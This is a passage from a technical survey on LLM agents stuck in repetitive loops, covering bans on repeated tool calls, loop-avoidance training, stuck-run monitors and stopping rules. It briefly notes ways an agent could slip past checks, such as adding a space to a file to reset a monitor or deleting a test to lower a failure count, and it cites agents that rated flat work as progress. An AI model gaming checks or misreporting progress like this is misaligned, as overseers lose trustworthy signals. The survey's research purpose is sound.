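The likely reason is that the rejected edits in a model's own run are ones it found promising. When the researchers went back to 120 points in these runs and removed the whole history, the models chose an edit the run had already rejected 51% of the time, compared with 30% when they could see the history. This resembles the earlier difference between a model's own calls and mistakes someone else put into its context. A test that uses arbitrary rejected options can therefore make a model look much better at avoiding repeats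 than it is in practice.

The average combines opposite effects in different models. The history made Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL-32B repeat themselves less, but it raised Mistral-Small-3.2's repeat rate by 31 percentage points. Deleting the examples of failures from Mistral's history lowered its rate by 31 points, while replacing them with unrelated text of about the same length lowered it by only 4. For Mistral, the amount of text seems to have mattered more than its content.

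More reasoning may reduce repeats. Of two versions of another Qwen model, the one that reasons before it answers repeated a rejected edit in 2 of 40 cases, while the other did so in 18. The two versions also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Blocking a repeat in the harness or the decoder

Gumaan compared six ways to handle a failed call, including the method described earlier of deleting failed steps from the record. All six were tested with Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same 24 office tasks. The table shows how many tasks the model solved, how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed one, and how many runs both used all their steps and contained a repeat.

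| What happens after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the call and the error | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Record the call and the error, and ban the call in the decoder | 10 | 8% | 12% |
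| Use the description and the decoder ban | 8 | 7% | 4% |
| Delete the failed step | 8 | 80% | 67% |

The description gives the tool's name and the kind of error, such as a badly formatted argument, but omits the text of the call, so the model has less to copy. In a separate test of probabilities, a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. The benefit therefore came from removing the text, not from the explanation. The model could still arrive at the same wrong call from the task and the list of tools, which may be why some repeats remained.

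The software enforces the decoder ban as the model writes, by comparing the tokens so far with each forbidden call. If they match all of a call except its last token, the software sets that token's probability to zero. It can't block the first token instead, because the correct call often begins the same way as the failed one. Gumaan found that the model didn't get round the ban by reordering arguments or changing spaces. The repeats that still occurred were malformed, such as calls with a missing bracket.

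The ban stopped most of the repetition but didn't help the agent solve any more tasks. About 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a tool call, which a ban on repeated calls can't correct. With only 24 tasks and one model, small differences between the other success figures may be due to chance.

A harness can also refuse to run a repeated call after the model writes it. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested such a blocker with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym. The share of tasks with loops among the calls that ran fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the model still proposed repeats about as often, in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. Its average number of steps (15.0 to 14.7) and success rate (25.1% to 25.3%) hardly changed. The blocker didn't reduce token use either, because the model still had to write every blocked call.

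A blocker can still be worthwhile if repeating the calls is slow, expensive or harmful. It changes what happens in the environment more than it changes the model's choices.

### What a ban adds when the model has to guess

A calculation shows when banning repeats should help an agent. In the earlier example of a model that couldn't tell its contexts apart, the model chose the easy action with probability 0.3 and each of the four hard actions with probability 0.175. At these probabilities, it needed about 5.7 attempts on average to find the one right action.

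Now suppose the harness forbids each action after it fails. The right action has to wait only for the wrong actions that the model happens to try first. The easy action comes before it with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.175) = 0.63, and each of the three wrong hard actions does so with probability 0.5. The average number of attempts is therefore

1 + 0.63 + 3 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1.

The effect is larger with greedy decoding, where a ban lets the model find the right action within five attempts instead of choosing the easy action forever.

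The gain from forbidding repeats depends on the agent having few alternatives. If the model can write a thousand slightly different versions of the same wrong call, forbidding ten of them leaves 990. The ban also assumes an action that failed once will fail again.

Classical tabu search also has the advantage of being able to score every permitted move before choosing one. When an action is banned, an agent takes the model's next most likely action, which may be no better than the banned one or may be something the agent isn't allowed to do. The aspiration rule is hard to apply to agents for a similar reason. A satisfiability search can check whether a forbidden flip would solve the problem, but an agent usually can't know the result of a tool call until it makes the call. A harness could try the call in a copy of the environment, if the task allows one.

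### Why an instruction not to repeat sometimes works

Gumaan's instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition. In the test of probabilities, it left the chance of repeating a failed call almost unchanged. In the free runs, repeats fell from 31% to 24% of failed actions, but with so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent also solved four more tasks and used fewer tokens with the instruction, so it may have helped in some way unrelated to repetition.

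Chen, Chen and Vong found a large effect from adding one sentence just before the model made its choice at the same 120 points in their runs. The table shows how often the model then chose an edit already rejected for the current version.

| Added sentence | Choices that repeated a rejected edit |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A neutral list of edits already in use or rejected | about 25% |
| The same list, with their status stated | 9% |
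| The same statement, with "Do not propose any of them" | 3% |

Most of the improvement came from labeling the edits as in use or rejected. The explicit prohibition added little for two of the three models, and its overall effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

The instructions differed in how much work they left to the model. Gumaan's was a general rule in the standing instructions, so the model had to find the failed calls in its history and compare its next call with them. The sentence in the other experiment listed the relevant edits together, immediately before the choice.

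The tasks differed too. A model choosing from 40 named edits can avoid a rejected one by writing another short name. In Gumaan's tests, the right call often shared most of its text with the wrong one, so copying the earlier text could easily reproduce the mistake. The models in the second experiment were also at least 48 times as large as the one in Gumaan's free runs. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

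A specific list doesn't always help. In the CodeGym tests described earlier, Qwen3-8B looped about as often with an explicit record of past actions in the summary as without one. A general reminder, given when the harness detected that the agent was stuck, didn't help either. The agent looped in 58.7% of runs with the reminder and 57.3% without it. Where the options have exact names, as in the 40-edit experiment, the harness could remove rejected ones from the menu instead of relying on the model to avoid them. Chen, Chen and Vong suggest this kind of filtering for systems that must never repeat, but they didn't test it.

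### Training a model to avoid its own loops

Unlike a blocker, training can change what the model proposes. Chen, Singh and colleagues collected examples from the agent's own runs. For each looping action, they looked for the first later action that was neither a loop nor the same call, and paired the two. They then trained the model to prefer the later action in the context where it had looped. The method needs no information about whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

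Let x be the context before the looping action y⁻, and let y⁺ be the action that later broke the loop. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model, each pair contributes the loss

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β, set to 0.05 here, controls how strongly the original model restrains the new one. The loss falls when y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻, even if both become less likely.

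In the training logs, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. The training therefore worked much like a learned ban, suppressing the old action far more than it taught the new one.

The choice of preferred action still mattered. When the researchers kept the looping actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history, 41.9% of runs looped after training, compared with 5.7% for the original pairs. When they trained only on the preferred actions, without the looping actions as examples to avoid, 37.7% of runs looped.

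The table shows the results on CodeGym with a compressed history, before and after training on each model's own pairs.

| Model | Loop rate | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
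| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but that explains only part of the improvement. Even among Qwen3-8B runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% before training to 29.2% after. The original model's extra steps also seem to have achieved little. On the 164 tasks that the trained Qwen3-8B answered within four steps on average, both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs, though the original took 13.0 steps and the trained version took 2.7.

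The main benefit for the two 8-billion-parameter models is therefore that they cost less to run. The three larger models also solved more tasks, perhaps because they could use the steps they saved. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several environments and tested it on AppWorld, its success rate slipped from 7.0% to 5.8%, even though its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%.

Training and blocking can work together. With both, Qwen3-8B looped in 1.3% of CodeGym tasks and solved 27.7%, though this result comes from a single run of the test.

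### What counts as the same action

Every ban needs a rule for deciding when two actions are the same. Glover used one in a problem about dividing weighted items among groups. If the search moves an item of weight 5 out of a group, the list blocks adding any item of weight 5 to that group for a while. Forbidding only the original item would be too narrow, because adding another item of the same weight would also undo the move. The rule is exact because the score depends only on the weights.

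Equivalent tool calls are usually hard to recognize. A ban on identical calls doesn't stop an agent from rewording a search, adding an unused argument or reading the same file with a different command.

A broader ban can block useful work. Chen, Singh and colleagues counted near-duplicate calls, which use the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments that return the same observation. With the full history, these made up 46.7% of Qwen3-8B's actions on CodeGym, compared with 6.6% for exact loops. A harness that blocked every near-duplicate would probably have stopped many useful actions, since near-duplicates were more common in solved tasks.

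The same problem can affect training. When the researchers also treated observations that were at least 90% alike as identical, training reduced the loop rate to 3.0% instead of 6.1%, but the success rate was 20.0% instead of 25.9%. The broader rule may have taught the model to avoid some useful actions, although a difference this size in one run could be partly chance.

Even an exact match can be a legitimate retry, such as running the same tests after an edit. Under compression, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls on CodeGym returned a new observation. A blocker that returns the earlier result for every repeated call would give outdated information in such cases.

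Training reduced these useful repeats as well. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested 80 points where the agent had made a call once and another attempt had returned a different result. The original model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the trained model in 36.1%. At points where the agent had looped, the rates were 16.5% and 8.3%. The trained model still repeated useful calls more often than looping ones, but it repeated both less often than the original model did.

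A better rule would ban repeating a call only while the state is unchanged. The harness could forbid the web-shop agent from rerunning the tests until a file changes. In the experiment with 40 edits, the rule would ban an edit only for the version of the agent that rejected it, since the edit might help after other changes. Such a rule would still miss reworded calls, but it would allow most useful retries.

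It works only if the harness can detect what has changed. A harness can compare files before and after an edit, but it can't inspect the internal state of a remote website or predict when someone will reply to an email. A failed call may also succeed on a second attempt because the network has recovered. For such calls, a temporary ban is safer than a permanent one. The harness could make the agent wait before it checks again, and lengthen the wait each time the answer stays the same. This would apply the idea behind reactive tabu search to a single call, with the tenure measured in minutes instead of moves.

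## Detecting that an agent is stuck

To block a repeated call, a harness only has to make a decision about that call. Before it restarts an agent, warns it or hands its task to a person, it must determine that the whole run has stalled. A monitor is a program or model that watches a run and signals when it appears stuck. The simplest monitors compare text, while the most demanding read the model's internal activations. All of them miss some stuck runs and flag some that are still making progress.

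### Identical steps and short cycles

The coding-agent platform OpenHands includes a monitor that is on by default and can halt a run. OpenHands lists five patterns that trigger it.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action returns the same observation | 4 times |
| The same action leads to an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages without making progress or hearing from the user | 3 in a row |
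| Two action–observation pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The context overflows | Repeated errors, no number given |

Chen and colleagues describe the first rule as requiring four repeats in a row. The web-shop agent can rerun its tests after every edit without triggering the rule, because each edit breaks the series. Waiting for several repeats also makes sense because one repeat is weak evidence of failure. In the CodeGym tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved about half of the tasks in which it looped at least once.

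None of the five rules detects a cycle of three calls. An agent could repeatedly search, open a page and go back without making the same call twice in a row or alternating between only two calls.

The rules also depend on what counts as the same action. OpenHands compares the tool, the content of the call and the thought the model wrote with it, so the same command with a reworded thought counts as a different action. Observations must match in content, so a test report that includes its running time may look new on every run.

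OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, documents a similar detector that ignores the order and formatting of a call's arguments. It also counts repeated calls that are too malformed to run. OpenRouter says the detector doesn't catch loops in which the inputs change. After the user writes a message, OpenHands looks only at the steps since that message, whereas OpenRouter keeps its earlier counts and so can quickly catch an agent that resumes repeating itself.

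### Repeated screens on a phone

A tap that is useful on one phone screen may be useless on another, so a monitor needs to track both the screen and the action. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe such a monitor in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* It is part of mobile-use, Minitap's system for operating Android apps. They tested the system on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps.

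After each step, the monitor computes a short code, called a hash, from the app in use and the text, type and status of every element on the screen. Screens with the same hash count as the same state. The hash leaves out the positions of elements and hides clock times, which would otherwise make the screen look new every minute. The monitor raises an alarm in any of these cases:

- The agent has taken the same action on the same screen at least 3 times in the last 12 steps.
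- Three actions in a row have left the screen unchanged, not counting waiting or taking notes.
- The last 8 steps have shown at most two different screens.

The first rule detects cycles of up to five steps. It misses a six-step cycle, which fits only twice into the last 12 steps. It also misses an agent that scrolls through an endless feed, because every screen is new.

The monitor raised 43 alarms, all in 22 of the 232 runs. When Favreau and colleagues removed it, the success rate on a subset of 90 tasks rose from 79.4% to 80.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −5.0 to +6.1 percentage points, so the monitor may have helped or harmed a little. It had few chances to affect the results, and the model already had instructions to change strategy after repeated failures.

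Loops also caused only a minority of failures. In a simpler version, where one model did all the work, Favreau and colleagues attributed 20 of 105 failures to repeated failing actions, so even a perfect loop detector would have left most failures in place. They attributed another 31 to errors in reading the screen or finding the right element on it.

### Similar steps and flat progress

An exact comparison misses repeated steps that are worded differently, so some monitors measure how similar two steps are. A common method converts each step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This can catch a reworded search, but like the stagnation score described earlier, it can also wrongly flag a small, decisive correction as a repeat.

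A language model can judge the steps instead. For one version of their stagnation score, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a scale on which 0.2 means a clearly different approach that builds on earlier results, 0.6 means a similar strategy with superficial changes, and 1.0 means a near-copy of a failed action. An agent that fails in a new way at every turn may therefore get a low score.

Asking a large model about every step is slow and expensive. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, instead trained a small text classifier for agents that operate desktop programs and websites. It reads the agent's last few thoughts and actions and estimates the probability that the agent is stuck. To get training labels, the researchers had a larger model label each run several times and discarded the cases where its answers disagreed.

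On runs it hadn't seen, the classifier found 92.0% of the stuck stretches, and 91.0% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure agreement with the larger model, which could share the classifier's mistakes. Discarding the disputed cases probably also made the test easier.

The classifier isn't given the task or the screen, so it can't detect when an agent is working smoothly towards the wrong goal. Wei and colleagues call this "silent semantic drift". To catch it, they trained a second classifier that is also given the task and detects completed milestones. At each detected milestone, a stronger model checks the work. Milestones were much harder to recognise. Only 59.4% of those the second classifier flagged were real, and it found 64.9% of all real milestones. When GPT-5.2 labelled the data twice, the agreement score was also lower for milestones (77%) than for being stuck (93%).

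A progress measure, such as the number of tests passed, can reveal stagnation even if every action is new. But the monitor needs a threshold for how many steps without improvement count as stuck. Suppose a healthy run has a 10% chance of improving at each step, independently of the other steps. It has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of going ten steps without improving, and the chance of having made no improvement doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th step. A threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms therefore wastes many steps on runs that really are stuck.

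The measure must also come from outside the agent. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a web service whose agents worked for about six weeks and judged each cycle of work by whether it produced a new analysis. They accepted all 57 cycles they evaluated, so a monitor that relied on their verdicts would never have raised an alarm, even though visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

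### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about what to write next. If p_i is the probability of option i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

With four equally likely options, the entropy H is 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one option has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is only 0.17. A model in a text loop assigns its next word a probability close to 1, so low entropy is a plausible warning sign for agents as well.

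*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* (Keyu Duan, Shieh and colleagues) found that the entropy of an agent's actions began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started looping. The paper's monitor uses a Mann–Whitney test to compare recent entropy values with a baseline from runs without loops. The test pairs each recent value with each baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. If entropy has not changed, this should happen in about half of the pairs.

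They also tried to prevent loops by raising the temperature or summarising the history. The better method for each model lowered the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% in Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Most of the loops still happened, though the weakness could be in the remedies rather than the warning.

Low entropy can also mean that the model has found the answer. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked reasoning models for their current answer partway through a problem. The entropy of the answer typically stayed high for a while and then dropped sharply. In one model, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. The study measured the entropy of answers rather than actions, but low entropy is probably ambiguous in agents too, since an agent that has just found the faulty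 line of code should be confident about its next edit.

Normal entropy doesn't rule out a problem either. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, studied agents during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The agents' entropy could remain stable while their reasoning settled into fixed templates. The text still varied, but it no longer depended on the input. The researchers call this "template collapse".

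### Reading the model's activations

A monitor that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, may find signs of trouble that aren't visible in the text. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) built one monitor that reads text and one that reads activations, and tested both with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The tasks were six-step reasoning exercises, such as discussing a paradox or designing an algorithm, so the results may not carry over to agents that use tools.

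After every second step, the text version has the same model review its last three steps. The model labels them as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, and can add a sentence of guidance to the context. These reviews took about 11% of the running time.

The activation version uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations in layer 28 of the model's 42, averaged over the last ten tokens. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe added no measurable delay. The monitor intervenes when the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning has degraded exceeds 0.55.

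Khan and Khan report that the text version reduced repetition by 52–62%, but this figure comes from two sessions on a single task, the liar paradox. In the larger test, with six tasks and three runs per condition, the text version made almost no difference to repetition on average.

The table shows how each version changed the quality scores in the larger test. The effect size is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. An effect size of 0 means no difference, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large.

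| Task | Text version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Start-up design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The average is +0.05 for the text version and +0.47 for the activation version, but the latter falls to +0.16 without the liar paradox. Each condition had only three runs, so chance could explain much of the variation. Gemma also judged the quality of its own work. In some runs, the monitor never intervened, yet scores matched or exceeded those without a monitor.

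The evidence that the probe recognises degraded reasoning is also thin. Comparing one degraded and one healthy example, it scored the degraded one higher 84% of the time. But Khan and Khan had only 10 degraded and 25 healthy examples, labelled by the text version of the monitor, and 84% was the best result among four layers. A second round of data collection produced just three degraded examples, too few for the same test.

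Two smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, did no better with the text version, even though it intervened about once per run. They probably couldn't act on the advice, even when the alarm was correct.

### Adding up weak evidence

One step that resembles an earlier step means little, but a long series of them is more suspicious. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s, adds up such evidence. Let x_t be the signal at step t, for example the similarity between this step and the most similar earlier one. The monitor keeps a running total,

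S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

which starts at 0, and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k should lie between the typical signal in a healthy run and the typical signal in a stuck one. The total then tends to stay near zero in a healthy run and to climb in a stuck one.

Suppose k = 0.6, h = 1 and the similarity is 0.9 at every step. Each step adds 0.3, so the total reaches 1.2 at the fourth step and CUSUM raises an alarm. A monitor that required a single similarity above 0.95 would never raise one. An occasional different step only delays the CUSUM alarm. With similarities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the total goes 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, and the alarm comes at the sixth step.

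The lower limit of 0 prevents a long healthy period from delaying a later alarm. Without it, twenty steps with a similarity of 0.4 would bring the total down to −4. The agent would then have to repeat itself for 17 steps instead of four to trigger the alarm.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the signal's distributions in healthy runs (f_0) and stuck runs (f_1) are known, the monitor can replace x_t − k with log(f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)), which is positive when the signal is more typical of a stuck run. Xu and colleagues used this version to detect when a model had settled on an answer, and they set out the classical results for it. In a healthy run, the average time until a false alarm is at least e^h steps. In a stuck run, the delay is roughly h/D steps, where D is the average amount that each step adds to the total. The table shows both times for D = 0.5.

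| Threshold h | Average steps until a false alarm, at least | Approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 148 | 10 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 14 |

As h increases, false alarms become exponentially rarer, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. These results assume that each step's signal is independent of the others and that both distributions are known. In agent runs, neighbouring steps share most of their context, so false alarms may be more frequent than in the table.

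Adding up evidence has also worked well in a related problem, detecting when a model starts making things up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that a trained form of CUSUM raised the alarm after 11–13 tokens, compared with 31 for a detector that judged each token separately. Both had the same false alarm rate, and the delays cover only the cases that each detector caught.

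### Predicting text loops before they start

Duan and colleagues, who built LoopBench, used CUSUM to predict statement loops, in which a model repeats whole sentences. They first trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations inside a loop from those in normal reasoning, and it was more than 99% accurate. A program can recognise repeated text without reading activations, so the classifier is useful mainly because its score tended to rise before the wording began to repeat.

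For each sentence i, the monitor averages the activations in the model's last layer into a vector h_i and computes

x_i = w·h_i + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. CUSUM then adds up these scores, with the average score in normal responses as the reference value. The threshold is at least as high as the largest total in a set of normal responses. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the monitor raises an alarm only if the total stays above the threshold for several sentences in a row.

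They tested eight models on roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses. The table shows results for five of them. "At once" means the monitor raised an alarm the first time the total crossed the threshold, and "after waiting" means the total had to stay past the threshold before the monitor raised an alarm. The last column gives the average warning time for loops that the monitor predicted after waiting.

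| Model | Loops predicted, at once | False alarms, at once | Loops predicted, after waiting | False alarms, after waiting | Sentences of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 44% | 74% | 24% | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 54% | 72% | 30% | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 52% | 64% | 30% | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 48% | 76% | 32% | 51 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 84% | 62% | 74% | 28% | 41 |

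Across all eight models, the monitor predicted 64–76% of loops after waiting and wrongly flagged 24–34% of normal responses. The warnings came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition, early enough to save a good deal of computation.

The false-alarm rate is higher than this threshold would suggest. Duan and colleagues set the threshold using 50 normal responses per model. A new response from the same distribution would have only about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2%, of having a higher total than all 50. The normal responses in the test may have differed from those 50, for example by being longer. A monitor used on a new kind of task could have the same problem.

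The method doesn't cover numerical loops. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online service don't normally provide.

### Why many alarms are false

Suppose an agent is stuck in 5% of windows (short stretches of a run), and a detector flags 90% of those windows and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 windows, it would on average flag 45 of the 50 stuck windows and 47.5 of the 950 healthy ones. Only 45 of its 92.5 alarms, or about 49%, would be correct.

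In general, let q be the share of windows that are stuck, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of healthy windows that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

If only 1% of windows are stuck, the same detector is right in just 15% of its alarms.

For this reason, results on test sets with many stuck cases can be misleading. The figures for the stuck classifier by Wei and colleagues imply that about 36% of their test windows were stuck and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. If only 5% of windows were stuck, about half of its alarms would be correct, compared with 91% in the test.

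The effect is larger for the text-loop predictor. On a test set with equal numbers of looping and normal responses, about three-quarters of its alarms for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would be correct. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, that model fell into statement loops in 6% of its responses. If the predictor performed as well there as on LoopBench, about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

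False alarms also accumulate over a long run. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of healthy windows, and windows are independent, a healthy run of 50 windows has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.25% per pair of windows, while still catching 81% of stuck pairs. But real windows aren't independent, because whatever causes one false alarm, such as a slow server, will often cause another at the next step.

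How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the harness responds to them. A short warning in the context does little harm, but stopping the run can throw away good work, as it did in the restart experiment on SWE-bench Verified.

### Repetition that is part of the work

Some tasks require an agent to repeat itself. Suppose an agent starts a computation that takes ten minutes and checks on it every 30 seconds. It will get the reply "still running" about 20 times. Chen and colleagues' definition counts every check after the first as a looping action. OpenHands would flag the agent as stuck after four checks if the model wrote the same thought each time.

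A detector can make exceptions for such tools. Minitap's monitor doesn't count waiting as a sign that the screen is stuck, and OpenRouter exempts its software's built-in task tools. For an ordinary command that checks a server, a harness could compare the total waiting time with how long the job normally takes.

A monitor can reset its count of repeated actions whenever a file changes, so that it doesn't flag an agent for rerunning tests after an edit. But an agent that adds a space to a file before each test run would then never trigger an alarm. Comparing the program's behavior before and after the edit would be more reliable, but it requires a test that can detect the change.

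Sometimes the same observations fit both a healthy run and a stuck one. A server may reply "still running" whether it is working normally or has crashed in a way its status message doesn't reflect. A monitor can't tell the two cases apart from those replies, however many it collects, so it needs other evidence, such as whether the job's output file is still growing.

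## What an agent needs to judge its own progress

Even when a monitor correctly detects that an agent's progress has leveled off, whether to stop the run depends on what further work is likely to achieve. The agent may be one step away from a fix, or it may be improving too slowly to justify continuing.

### What code can guarantee about stopping

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist.

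The theorem rules out any method that can judge every program, but many particular programs are easy to judge. It also assumes unlimited memory. An agent and its files have a finite number of possible states, but that number is too large for its being finite to help in practice.

A step budget avoids the problem. A run limited to 200 steps will end if each model call and tool call also has a time limit. However, reaching the limit doesn't show whether step 201 would have solved the task.

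Another way to prove that a process stops is to find a ranking function, which assigns every state a whole number, zero or greater, that falls at every step. If the number starts at 40, the process can take at most 40 steps. For an agent that converts 40 files to a new format, one per step, the number of files left is a ranking function, as long as no converted file goes back on the list.

The number of failing tests is not a ranking function for debugging, because it can rise on the way to a fix. Suppose the web shop's program stores prices as decimal fractions, and rounding errors make one test fail. The agent switches to whole cents, which breaks five more tests until it has updated all the code that reads prices. The count goes from 1 to 6, then to 3 and finally to 0. A harness could reject every change that doesn't lower the count. That would guarantee that the run ends, but it would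 make the agent a hill climber that can't leave a local optimum.

A pair of numbers works better. Let m be the lowest number of failing tests so far, and let c be the number of steps left in which to beat it. c starts at a fixed number k and resets to k whenever a step lowers m. Any other step lowers c by 1. The run ends when either number reaches 0. If pairs are compared by m first, and by c only when m is tied, the pair falls at every step, even when the current number of failing tests rises. A run that starts with m failing tests lasts at most m × k steps, or 150 steps for five failing tests and k = 30. The countdown resembles Glover's stopping rule for tabu search, which counts the steps since the last new best candidate.

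The proof guarantees that the run will end, but it may end without succeeding. The proof also holds only if the harness locks the set of tests in advance, because otherwise an agent could lower m by deleting a test.

### The value of one more step

Choosing k means deciding how much unrewarded work is worth paying for. Metareasoning, the study of how a system should choose its own computations, treats this as an ordinary decision. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald compare the benefit of a computation with its cost:

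value of computation = E[value of the best choice afterwards] − value of the best choice now − cost.

Suppose the web-shop agent can deliver its patch or hand the task back to the user. A correct patch is worth 100, a wrong one −100, and handing the task back is worth 0. If the patch has a 60% chance of being correct, delivering it is worth 60 − 40 = 20 on average. With a test that always reveals whether the patch is correct, the agent would deliver only correct patches and hand the task back otherwise, for an average of 60. The test therefore adds 40, and is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If the patch has a 99% chance of being correct, the average is 98 without the test and 99 with it, so the test adds only 1.

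A computation has value only if its result could change what the agent does. Looking for a tenth source has no value if the agent will give the same answer whatever it finds. An accurate estimate of its chance of success matters just as much. An agent that puts its chance at 99% when it is really 60% will skip a test that could help raise it by up to 40 percentage points.

The plateau problem also arises when an agent weighs benefits against the resources it uses. If it looks only one step ahead, it can stop too early. Suppose a program has two faults. Fixing both is worth 10, fixing only one is worth nothing, and each fix uses resources worth 1. The first fix alone has a net value of −1, so the agent stops before making it, although the two fixes together would gain 8.

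Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) studied this decision for anytime algorithms, which always have some answer available and usually improve it with more time. Their monitor takes into account how variable the improvement is, how the value of an answer changes with time, how well the monitor can estimate the answer's quality, and what monitoring itself costs. Their later paper, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end to find the best decision at each point. In a simple version, if the current answer has quality q at time t, the best achievable value is

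V(q, t) = max( U(q, t), Σ P(q′ | q) V(q′, t + 1) ).

The first term is the value of stopping now. The second averages over the qualities q′ that the answer might have after one more period of work. Because V on the right includes the option of working further, an agent following this rule would keep working after the first fix in the example.

The probabilities P(q′ | q) come from earlier runs of the same algorithm on similar problems. A harness rarely has comparable runs for an agent, because the agent's tasks vary widely and its model may change every few months. The harness often can't observe q directly either.

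### Predicting a run's length from its first steps

A fixed cutoff ignores everything that happens during a run. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Eric Horvitz, Henry Kautz and colleagues trained statistical models to improve restarts in classical search. The models predicted a solver's running time from the problem's structure and the solver's behaviour during the run. *Dynamic Restart Policies*, by Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, then used such observations to update the expected distribution of run lengths and choose when to restart.

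In the earlier example, half of all runs take 10 steps, the rest take 1,000, and a cutoff of 10 gives an average total of 20 steps. Suppose a predictor labels each run as short or long after two steps, and the program abandons those labeled long. If the labels are always right, the average total falls to 12. If the predictor mislabels a share e of each kind of run, and the cutoff of 10 still applies, the average total is 12/(1 − e). The predictor saves steps if it is right more than 60% of the time. Even weak early signs can be useful when starting a new run takes little time.

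An agent needs a prediction about the task as well as the run, because a failed attempt suggests that the next one will fail too. *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies*, by Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, addresses this in solvers by updating the estimated difficulty of a new problem during the search. Their *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (2002) drops the assumption that runs are independent and uses dynamic programming to compute a restart policy in advance. Both papers are closer to an agent's situation than the fixed-cutoff theory is.

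### Whether models notice a loop

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change course after repeated failures in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and found runs in which an agent kept repeating a useless action. They froze these runs at the third repetition and, as a more extreme case, at the sixth. Then they gave the frozen histories to a range of models and had each choose the next action.

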